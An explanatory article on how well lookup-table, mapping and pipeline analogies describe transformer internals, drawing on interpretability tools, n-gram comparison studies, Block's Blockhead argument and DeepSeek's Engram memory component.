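# How well the lookup-table, mapping and pipeline analogies describe what happens inside transformer models

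## What is a transformer made of, and what do the three analogies claim?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, at each point in it, the probability of every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a model's layout and training procedure but not what it learns, and training produces a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how those numbers produce the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

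People who explain transformers, including researchers, tend to use simpler analogies. Some describe a lookup table, which stores answers and returns the one filed under a given question. Some describe a mapping, a rule that turns the vector (a list of numbers) for one word into the vector for another. Others describe a pipeline, in which each layer does one job and passes its result to the next. All three analogies have some basis in research on real models. Experiments can test whether one of them is true of a given model, but only if it is stated precisely enough that it could turn out false.

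### From a prompt to a probability

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show non-experts the inside of a language model. The model completes the prompt with "Rome".

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which it takes from the matching row of a large matrix called the embedding. This step is literally a table lookup. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, each row holds 768 numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) lists this size and the others given below.

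From here on, every token position has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for it and the view that goes with the name: the stream does no processing itself, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. For one position and one layer, the whole update is

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

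where h_l is the vector that enters layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention heads add, and m_l is what its feed-forward layer adds, working from h_l + a_l. If one writes this out for all the layers in turn, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything that any component added on the way. (The model also rescales the vector before each component, a step called layer normalisation, which the equation leaves out.)

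Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 has 12 of them in each layer. A head multiplies the current position's vector by one matrix to get a query q, and multiplies the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by a second matrix to get a key k for each. It scores each of these positions by q · k / √64, where 64 is the length of the query and key vectors, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. A third matrix turns each position's vector into a value. The head averages the values, weighted by the shares, and a fourth matrix converts that average into a vector of 768 numbers, which is added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes, because different matrices determine each.

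Attention can never draw on later positions. In the prompt about the Colosseum, the last position starts with the vector for "of" and, in GPT-2, a marker of its place in the sequence. Nothing in this starting vector concerns Rome or any building, so any information about the Colosseum that the model uses there must arrive through attention.

The feed-forward layer, by contrast, works on each position separately. It computes

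m = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

with x standing for h_l + a_l. The matrix W_1 stretches the vector, typically to four times its length; the function σ bends the result, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero; and W_2 brings it back to the original length. Each number in the stretched middle is a neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, leave out the b terms and rewrite the output as a sum in which every neuron contributes one fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, and it is this form that led some researchers to read the layer as a store of keys and values. Newer models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use more elaborate attention and feed-forward layers. Those changes affect how the model computes a_l and m_l, and the adding stays as it was.

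After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "Rome" scored 5, "Paris" 3 and "the" 2, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Since the final vector is a sum, the score for "Rome" is a sum too, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into the amounts that individual heads and feed-forward layers contributed directly.

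The model makes such a prediction at every position, including the one after "The". Lincroft and colleagues found that this confused the thirteen philosophy graduate students in their workshop, who had expected a single prediction at the end. To write more than one token, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

All the matrices in this account are weights, also called parameters. Training starts them at random values and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct next token slightly more probable. After training, they stay constant whatever the user types. The vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input and discards when the run ends. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares editing a weight to very precise brain surgery, whereas editing an activation changes a component's response only for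 the moment. The difference between weights and activations matters for every claim about where a model "keeps" something. If a model completes the Colosseum prompt correctly with no help from the rest of the text, the connection with Rome must somehow be in its weights. If the user's text has just mentioned that the Colosseum is in Rome, the activations may be enough to produce the answer.

### What each analogy commits one to

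A strict lookup table returns an entry only for its exact key. Any other key returns nothing, even if it is close to one in the table. The entries are also independent, so correcting one doesn't change the others.

Suppose a model saw "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome" in training and no other sentence about the building. If the model worked like a lookup table, it should fail to complete "The city where tourists visit the Colosseum is" correctly. And if somebody edited the model to place the Colosseum in Naples, it should still place the Pantheon in Rome. The claim about missing keys can't be tested as stated, because softmax gives probabilities for any input, even gibberish. A fair version is that on an unseen key the model does no better than a default guess, such as the most common tokens in the language.

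Writers use "lookup table" to describe the whole model, one layer or one stored fact, and evidence about one of these applies poorly to the others.

Applied to the whole model, the lookup-table analogy is close to literally true for a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues describe. This model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so it does best by approximating a table of how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But the entries in this table are not independent, as the analogy requires. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, the table has some 2.5 billion cells, and the model has to produce them all from two matrices that together hold about 77 million numbers. The cells therefore share weights and cannot all match the counts exactly.

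Applied to one layer, the lookup-table analogy usually refers to the feed-forward layer, and the claim to test is that each of its neurons responds to one recognisable key. Applied to one fact, it means that the link from the Colosseum to Rome, for example, is stored in a particular place where an engineer could find it and overwrite it. There is already reason for caution about this second claim. Quanta Magazine reports that, even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change what the model has learned about it by altering another part, whereas changing an entry in a lookup table means editing that entry.

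The mapping analogy grew out of older work on word vectors. As Ferrando and colleagues recount, Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the result to the vector for France gives a point close to Paris. For transformers, the claim is that one fixed function covers a whole relation. For example, the same function would turn the vector for any landmark into the vector for the landmark's city, whatever the surrounding text. A stronger version adds that the function is simple, such as an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

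The mapping analogy is trivially true if the function takes the whole prompt as input, because a transformer with constant weights is a fixed function of its prompt. The analogy is informative only if the function takes the subject alone, and then it can fail in several ways. A map fitted to fifty landmarks might give the wrong answer for another landmark. Different sentences about the same relation might need different maps. If a prompt opens with a story in which engineers have moved the Colosseum to Paris, the model's answer might follow the story, but a function of "Colosseum" alone could not take the story into account. Changing "city" to "country" is not a counterexample, because it changes the relation and the analogy allows one function for each relation.

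A pipeline has separate stages in a fixed order, and each stage needs the output of the one before. The best-known support for this analogy comes from 2019 work on BERT, an early transformer from Google. Ferrando and colleagues summarise the finding as a hierarchy in which parts of speech and sentence structure appear in earlier layers than information about who did what to whom. For the Colosseum prompt, one might imagine one stage that joins the four pieces of the word into a name, another that finds the city and a third that prepares the answer.

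The pipeline analogy is partly true by construction, since the layers run in the same order on every input, but the rest of it does not follow from the architecture. Under the update equation, layer 10 receives the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists until some layer deletes it. Layer 10 might therefore depend heavily on layer 3 and hardly at all on layer 9. The pipeline analogy assumes that trained models make little use of this freedom. If it is right, each job stays in the same layers from one prompt to the next, and damage to an early stage leaves the later ones without usable input.

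### The tools

To test such claims, researchers either read a model's activations or change them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the landmark in a sentence is in Italy. If the probe does well on examples that were not in its training data, the activations contain that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that this does not show that the model uses the information. A flexible probe may also have learned the task itself.

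Ablation switches a component off by overwriting its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the model no longer answers "Rome", it needed the component for something, but it is hard to tell for what. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the component might deal with the landmark, with the fact that the sentence is in English, or with the fact that it states a location. If the model still answers "Rome", the component may still matter in normal running, because other parts sometimes compensate for its loss. In one study that the paper cites, they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

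Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the pasted activation carries information about the landmark. Patching can show that an activation is sufficient for a behaviour or, in the opposite set-up, necessary for it, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For instance, if two heads can each do a job alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing. The results also hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used.

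The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from a middle layer, as if it came from the last layer. This shows how a prediction develops across layers, but it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which they often do not. A variant called the tuned lens learns an affine map for each layer to correct the mismatch. Both show what can be decoded from a vector, but not how the model uses it. For example, Lincroft and colleagues applied the lens to the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that vector into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

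Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more features (directions that stand for something, such as a topic) than its vectors have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. To try to separate these features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild an activation vector from a handful of entries in a large dictionary of directions. A transcoder uses the same approach to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Many entries match something a person can name, but they are still an approximation and not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

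### Three grades of accuracy

An analogy can be accurate in more than one sense, and it helps to have names for them.

The least demanding kind of match is an output match, which means that the simple device and the model give the same answers on the tested prompts. A printed list of landmarks and their cities might match a model in this way, and so might a well-travelled tour guide, although the list and the guide produce their answers in entirely different ways.

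For a causal match, the parts of the analogy must correspond to parts of the model, so that interfering with a part has the effect the analogy implies. Researchers test whether a part is necessary by removing it to see if the behaviour disappears, and whether it is sufficient by keeping only that part to see if the behaviour remains. A causal match is nearly always a matter of degree, because real models rarely pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the set of components that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

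A predictive match means that the analogy gives the right answer about cases that nobody used to build it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this in its standard for strong evidence of a circuit, under which the effect should carry over to held-out examples as well as pass patching and ablation tests. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the predictive value of explanations in general by asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and taking the difference in how often they are right.

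Meeting one of these grades does not guarantee meeting another. Counts of which tokens tend to follow which can predict a fair amount of unseen text without resembling anything inside the model. A patching experiment can find real causes on forty prompts with the same structure but give misleading results when the wording changes. Someone who claims that the Colosseum's location is an entry in a table should be able to predict, before running the edited model, how it will complete "The airport nearest to the Colosseum is".

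## How much of a language model could a table of text patterns replace?

If a language model were a lookup table, someone could in principle write out the table and throw the model away. Decades before transformers existed, philosophers worked out what such a table would have to contain. More recently, researchers have measured how often tables of short text patterns give the same answers as a model. In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on models with such a table built in.

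### Blockhead and its size

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can chat by typed messages for an hour just by searching a tape. Block, a philosopher, was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, which is roughly what the Turing test measures. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers records on the tape every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is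 up.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, he would credit the programmer who thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it.

Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating it as a null hypothesis about language models, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They take it seriously because neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to discover, and because lawsuits against OpenAI document models reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text. Millière and Buckner still think language models are more than Blockheads, because the models also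 blend patterns from their training data into new text.

A table with one row for each possible prompt would be almost entirely empty after training, even if prompts were only ten tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are 50,000^10 possible ten-token prompts, or roughly 10^47. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Google trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion, according to Millière and Buckner. A training text of 10^13 tokens, nearly three times as long as PaLM 2's, would contain at most 10^13 different ten-token sequences, because each starts at a different token. It could therefore fill at most one row in every 10^34.

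This sum slightly understates what a table could do, because nearly all of the empty rows are gibberish that nobody would type. Block mentions an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If the number grows at a steady rate with length, there are about 10^15 of ten words, which is only a hundred times the size of the training text. So at ten tokens a table might cover a useful share of what people write. But the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that only 10^15 of Miller's sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe, and people now give language models prompts much longer than an hour's conversation.

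A table of only the contexts that occurred in training would not fit inside a model either. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, or one for every 29 tokens of its training text.

Block knew that his machine was too big to build, but he replied that it only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence and a definition must hold in every possible case. Someone who claims that ChatGPT is a lookup table can't give the same answer, because that claim is about a machine that exists. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post, introduces a direct reply to Block titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

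The arithmetic doesn't rule out smaller tables. Short patterns recur often, so a table of two-token or five-token runs fills up quickly. A table might also match text approximately, for instance by ignoring an adjective. Block suggested combining a smaller store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" for the rest.

### What counting can predict

An n-gram model is the standard table of short patterns. To predict the next token, it takes the last n − 1 tokens and calculates the share of their occurrences in a body of text that were followed by each token. If a run of four tokens occurred 200 times and "dog" followed it 50 times, "dog" gets a probability of 25 per cent. If the run never occurred, the model can drop the earliest token and try again, which is known as backing off.

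Developers of n-gram models usually stopped at five tokens because the tables grow so fast as the runs get longer. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, estimate that a table of all five-token runs in 1.4 trillion tokens of text would take up 28 terabytes. Instead of a table, their system stores the text itself and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the system can count them by finding the first and the last. It can therefore use the longest run at the end of a prompt that also occurs in the text, whatever its length.

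Liu and colleagues built such an index on the Pile, a public collection that came to 360 billion tokens after they removed documents overlapping with their test set. They used it to predict each next token in documents written by people, and counted a prediction as correct if the actual token got more than half of the probability. The system was right for 47 per cent of tokens, compared with 29 per cent for a five-gram model built on the same text. Its accuracy rose above 75 per cent when it could match fifteen or more preceding tokens. But for half of the tokens, the longest match was six tokens or fewer, as expected from the arithmetic above.

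The system was good at completing a long word such as "hippopotamus", a phrase such as "born in", or the name "Trinity College" once the first piece was there. It was poor at producing the first token of a name, which is often where a sentence states a fact. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the difficult token is "Rome", because "in the city of" could come before any city. A longer match would include "Colosseum", but it would work only if the same sentence were already in the text.

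Liu and colleagues also tested their index on text written by language models, since predicting human text doesn't show what a model does. They had models from the Llama 2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo families continue the first fifty tokens of each document. The index's predictions agreed with the models' text about as often as with people's. Text from larger models matched slightly longer runs in the index and agreed with its predictions slightly more often. Agreement was erratic when the models always chose their most probable token. For the smallest Llama 2 model, it dropped sharply at certain match lengths, four tokens apart. A table of counts gives no reason to expect these drops, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they come from the way transformers encode position.

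They also mixed the index's probabilities with those of the models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-J's perplexity fell from 6.51 to 5.85, although GPT-J had been trained on the Pile. This is evidence against the view that the models contain the table, because if GPT-J's weights already held those counts and it used them well, adding them again should have changed very little. In preliminary tests, the mixture did worse at open-ended writing, a task people actually use these models for. The index sometimes supplied a totally irrelevant token, and the model then went off topic.

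### How closely tables match models

The highest published agreement figures come from Nguyen (2024), *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, and they need careful reading. Nguyen trained small transformers so that he could count everything in their training data. One had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and another had 1.4 billion and was trained on Wikipedia.

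His tables allow approximate matching. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can keep the token, drop it, or accept any token in its place. Given "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed exactly those three words in training. A second drops "tired" and looks up what followed "the dog", and a third looks up what followed "the", any word at all, and "dog". Written as a formula, each rule gives the next token t the probability

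R(t) = (occurrences of the pattern followed by t) / (occurrences of the pattern followed by anything)

There are several hundred such rules. For every token in a set of unseen texts, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's prediction and checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first. The table shows how often they did, with up to seven tokens of context.

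| Rules allowed | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: longest match, with backing off | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Best rule that may also accept any token in a place | 78.0% | 65.0% |

With a different measure of closeness, the bottom row rises to 79 and 68 per cent, the figures in the paper's abstract. But every result below the top row depends on choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction. With one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, this procedure would match any model perfectly, but the agreement would be meaningless. Nguyen points out this problem and also reports the distance between the rule's and the model's full sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With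 the largest set of rules, the average distance was 0.27 for the stories and 0.39 for Wikipedia, so even the best-fitting rule leaves much of the prediction unaccounted for.

Only the top row describes a table that someone could run in place of the model, and it disagrees with the Wikipedia model more often than it agrees. The gap between the top and bottom rows shows that much of what the tables lack is a way to choose which parts of the context matter for a given prediction. In Nguyen's experiment, that choice comes from the model itself, because the experimenter infers it from the model's output. Nguyen says that his rules describe predictions without explaining them. Explaining a prediction would require saying in advance which rule applies.

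Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. The fit was best where all five made similar predictions, and in those cases some simple rule usually came close to them. Predictions also tended to be close to the counts for contexts that occurred often in training, but with many exceptions. Among seven-token contexts that had occurred only once, some predictions were close to the matching table entry and others were almost entirely different from it.

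Nguyen also followed the models through training. Early on, their predictions came to resemble those of short rules. Later, they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. So a small table seems to describe a model fairly well at one stage of training, but less well later. These models were small even by the standards of 2024, and Nguyen thinks it clear that the leading models of the time went well beyond n-gram rules. His example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Answering it has little to do with which tokens followed which in training.

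Perhaps transformers could act as n-gram tables but don't, because other methods predict language better. Svete and Cotterell proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) then tested transformers trained on artificial languages generated by n-gram models. But when the probabilities for each context were arbitrary, the transformers did worse than simple counting. A lookup table is ideal for this task, because no entry gives any information about another.

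### Two different claims about "lookup tables"

People who call a language model a glorified lookup table are sometimes describing which tasks it can do rather than how it works inside. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft that the economist Tom Cunningham put online in April 2026, holds that a model can do a task if it has trained on "sufficiently similar" ones, and otherwise fails. Cunningham's example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. According to the theory, a good chess player should be only somewhat worse at chmess, but a language model should be far worse because it learned chess largely by imitation. A model can also do a rare task if the task breaks down into common ones. For example, it can give the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia because each half is familiar, even though hardly anyone has ever asked for both at once.

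This theory is about which tasks go well, and it depends mostly on what counts as "sufficiently similar". A strict lookup table can't make use of similarity, so it fails on any chess position missing from the table as well as on chmess. The theory could be true of a model that computes its answers by elaborate general methods, provided that it learned those methods only for familiar kinds of task. Nguyen's agreement figures concern individual tokens, so they aren't evidence for or against the theory. The draft is unfinished, with some empty headings and a note to fix a passage about how long tasks take, and it offers no way to measure similarity. Without one, it is hard to say what result would refute the theory, since a defender can always explain a success by supposing that the data contained something similar.

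In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a common sceptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Blockhead, relying on n-gram statistics or at best on a wider set of shallow correlations. They think interpretability research has made this view increasingly hard to hold.

Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that became active when a text named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, in various languages, and also when the model received a picture of the bridge. Only the bridge activated it most strongly, so it was not simply a feature for landmarks. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

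Blockhead's tape holds separate conversations about the bridge in English and in French, and altering one leaves the other unchanged. In Claude, a single direction was active for all these inputs, and changing it changed the answers to questions on any subject. This violates the independence of entries, one of the two properties that define a lookup table. The dramatic replies came from setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which never happens in ordinary use, so they are weaker evidence about everyday operation than the range of inputs that activate the feature.

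Beckmann and Queloz also cite grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and performs badly on new ones. After much more training, it rather suddenly does well on new examples, and measures of its internal complexity usually fall, as if it had replaced a long list with a short rule. Grokking shows that continued training can turn something like a table into something else, but it does not show that this has happened for any particular ability of a commercial model.

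In their account, a model contains a hierarchy of mechanisms. Table-like ones, such as verbatim memories and n-gram statistics, are near the bottom, and more sophisticated ones exist alongside them. The researchers think asking which mechanism handles a given task is more useful than asking what kind of thing a language model is. This view fits the counts better than either extreme does. A mechanism that finishes a word like "hippopotamus" may well work much like a table, and it would explain many of the tokens on which Liu and colleagues' index succeeded.

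### DeepSeek's Engram

If part of a model's work is like looking things up in a table, giving the model an actual table should free the rest of it for other work. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tested this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), using a component called Engram.

Cheng and colleagues take their motivating example, the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", from earlier work by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who used a method that has a model describe in words what one of its own vectors stands for. The model described the vector at "Wales" as a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a country in Europe in the third, a title held by queens in the fourth, and the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales in the fifth. The description didn't mention Diana until the sixth layer. The model took six layers to put together a meaning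 that never changes, which Cheng and colleagues regard as using a lot of computation to rebuild a table entry each time the phrase comes up.

Researchers had added tables to transformers before Engram. *N-Grammer* (2022), by Roy and colleagues, sorted tokens into groups and gave the transformer a table of vectors for sequences of these groups. It matched a larger transformer in quality and ran significantly faster. Other designs add n-gram vectors to the ordinary embedding at the input. Engram differs mainly in placing the table deeper in the network, where the model can use the context to weight each entry.

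At each position, Engram works as follows.

1. It merges trivial variants of tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space before it. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. There are about 10^15 possible keys of three tokens, far too many for each to have its own row.
3. It therefore applies a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles a key into a row number. Different keys sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight different functions for each key length, each with its own table, and joins the rows it finds into one long vector e. Two keys that share a row in one table will rarely do so in all eight.
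4. It compares e with h, the current vector in the residual stream, to compute a gate α between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the retrieved content by α, blends in a little from nearby positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in the vector, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before the blending, the table contributes α W_V e. Training adjusts the matrices W_K and W_V as well as the rows of the table. The formula resembles an attention head's comparison of queries with keys, except that there is only one candidate, so the formula only determines how strongly to weight it.

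The address depends only on the tokens, as in a lookup table, so the computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table with 100 billion parameters in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, the model ran at most 2.8 per cent slower. In other respects, Engram is looser than a strict table. Keys that collide share a row, and an unseen key still returns something. Each row holds a vector for later layers to use rather than an answer, and the gate can block it. Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the ends of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". They showed only the clearest of the eight gate values at each token, and they note that not all of them follow a pattern that people can interpret.

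### How large should the table be?

DeepSeek has come close to measuring how much of a language model a table could replace, though all the numbers are the developer's own. The comparison models use a design called mixture of experts. Each feed-forward layer consists of many separate networks, the experts, and every token passes through only a few of them, so most of the model's parameters are idle at any moment. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant, and moved a varying share of the idle parameters from experts into a table.

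Models did best with 20 to 25 per cent of the spare parameters in the table and worse with either more or less. In the larger of two series, with about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109 near the best point. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a drop of 0.0139 means that the geometric mean of this probability was about 1.4 per cent higher. The gain was small, but it required no extra parameters or computation. The best share was about the same in the smaller series.

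With about 60 per cent of the spare parameters in the table, the models still did roughly as well as those with no table. Nine tenths of the parameters in these models are spare, so more than half of the model had become a table of two- and three-token patterns. Beyond that point the models got worse, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime". Even the table-heavy models did the same amount of computation for each token as before, so the table replaced stored parameters, not the work that the model does on its input.

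In a separate series, the table grew with nothing removed. As the number of rows rose from about 258,000 to 10 million, the loss fell by about the same amount with each doubling.

### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for each token. MoE-27B selects from 72 experts in each layer, while Engram-27B selects from 55 and uses the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table that feeds layers 2 and 15 of its 30. The scores below come from the paper's results table.

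| Benchmark | What it tests | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| CMMLU | exam questions in Chinese | 57.9 | 61.9 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| DROP | reading, with some arithmetic | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval | programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
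| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA | facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the figure here is 3.0. The gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the same test, is 3.4.

The two purest tests of factual recall gained least from the table, while the reasoning tasks in BBH gained 5 points, even though one might expect a table to help most with trivia. The pattern isn't consistent, since the Chinese exams gained more than the mathematics tests did, and WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by only 0.2. Cheng and colleagues' explanation draws on the Diana example. If the table supplies the meaning of a set phrase at layer 2, the next few layers no longer have to assemble it and can start on the problem.

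The paper supports this with two measurements. The logit lens showed that the early layers of Engram-27B were closer to the final prediction than those of MoE-27B. The second measurement, centred kernel alignment, is high when inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other. By this measure, layer 5 of Engram-27B was most like about layer 12 of MoE-27B.

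Seven layers is a striking difference, but it does not show that the model gains seven extra layers of reasoning, because the comparison used vectors at the last token of named entities, where a table of names should make the most difference. Neither measurement connects the earlier layers to the higher BBH scores. That would require showing that the tasks that gained most are those for which the model without the table has too few layers.

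Better evidence comes from moving the table around in a smaller model with 12 layers. Without a table, the model's loss was 1.808. A single table at layer 2 reduced it to 1.770, and the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper. This would make sense if the table replaces some of the processing done in the early layers, but it is harder to explain if the table only stores facts. Layer 1 was also worse than layer 2, presumably because no attention has taken place by layer 1, so the gate has no context to use.

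Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table also frees attention heads from joining neighbouring tokens into phrases, so they can attend to tokens further back. They compared MoE-27B with an earlier version of Engram-27B that had the same loss, so that the result would not just reflect a better model overall. After giving both the same additional training on long texts, they tested them on finding several scattered items in a long document. MoE-27B scored 84.2 and Engram-27B 97.0. On the easiest version of the task, with a single item to find, Engram-27B did slightly worse, at 97.6 against 100.

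In the last experiment, Cheng and colleagues switched off only the table in the finished model. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their former level, with TriviaQA lowest. Scores on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the answer, stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. They infer that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the table.

That goes further than the test allows. As they acknowledge, the model never ran without its table in training, so switching the table off also puts the remaining layers in a situation they are not adapted to. Their own account of Diana also suggests another reading. The table may mainly identify who or what a name refers to, while many of the facts about that person are stored in later layers, which can't retrieve them without that identification. Both readings predict that trivia scores collapse and that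 reading comprehension mostly survives. In either case, the facts did not need a table. MoE-27B, which never had one, answers 48.8 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, whereas Engram-27B would answer about 15 per cent without its table.

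## What associations between tokens does a model learn, and does attention look them up?

DeepSeek's researchers added a table of token patterns to a transformer. An ordinary transformer has no such table, but it still learns associations between tokens during training. In the smallest models, researchers can multiply out the weights and read these associations directly. Attention can also be compared to a lookup, but it searches the prompt rather than a store of things learned in training.

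### Pairs of tokens

The simplest association links a token to the one that follows it. In the transformer without layers that Elhage and colleagues describe, the score of a possible next token is the dot product of the current token's embedding and the candidate's vector in the unembedding. For all pairs at once, this is the matrix product

T = W_U W_E

where W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding. T is a table with one score for each pair of tokens. In a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and vector length, it has about 33 scores for every number in the two matrices.

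To see the effect of this shortage, suppose that each vector had only one entry, so that a score was the product of two numbers. The model must give high scores to "Barack Obama", "New York" and "Hong Kong". For a positive score, the two numbers in a pair must have the same sign. With three pairs and only two signs, at least two pairs must share a sign. If "Barack Obama" and "New York" share one, then "Barack York" and "New Obama" also get positive scores, even if no training text contained them.

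GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, which leaves far more room, but the constraint remains. T has a rank of at most 768, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 suitably chosen rows, and the model can't set one score without affecting others. This can also help, because tokens with similar followers can share most of their pattern. A rare first name, for example, may get sensible predictions from what the model learned about common ones. Elhage and colleagues mention a similar result from 2014, in which Levy and Goldberg showed that many older word embeddings also amount to compressed tables of which words occur together.

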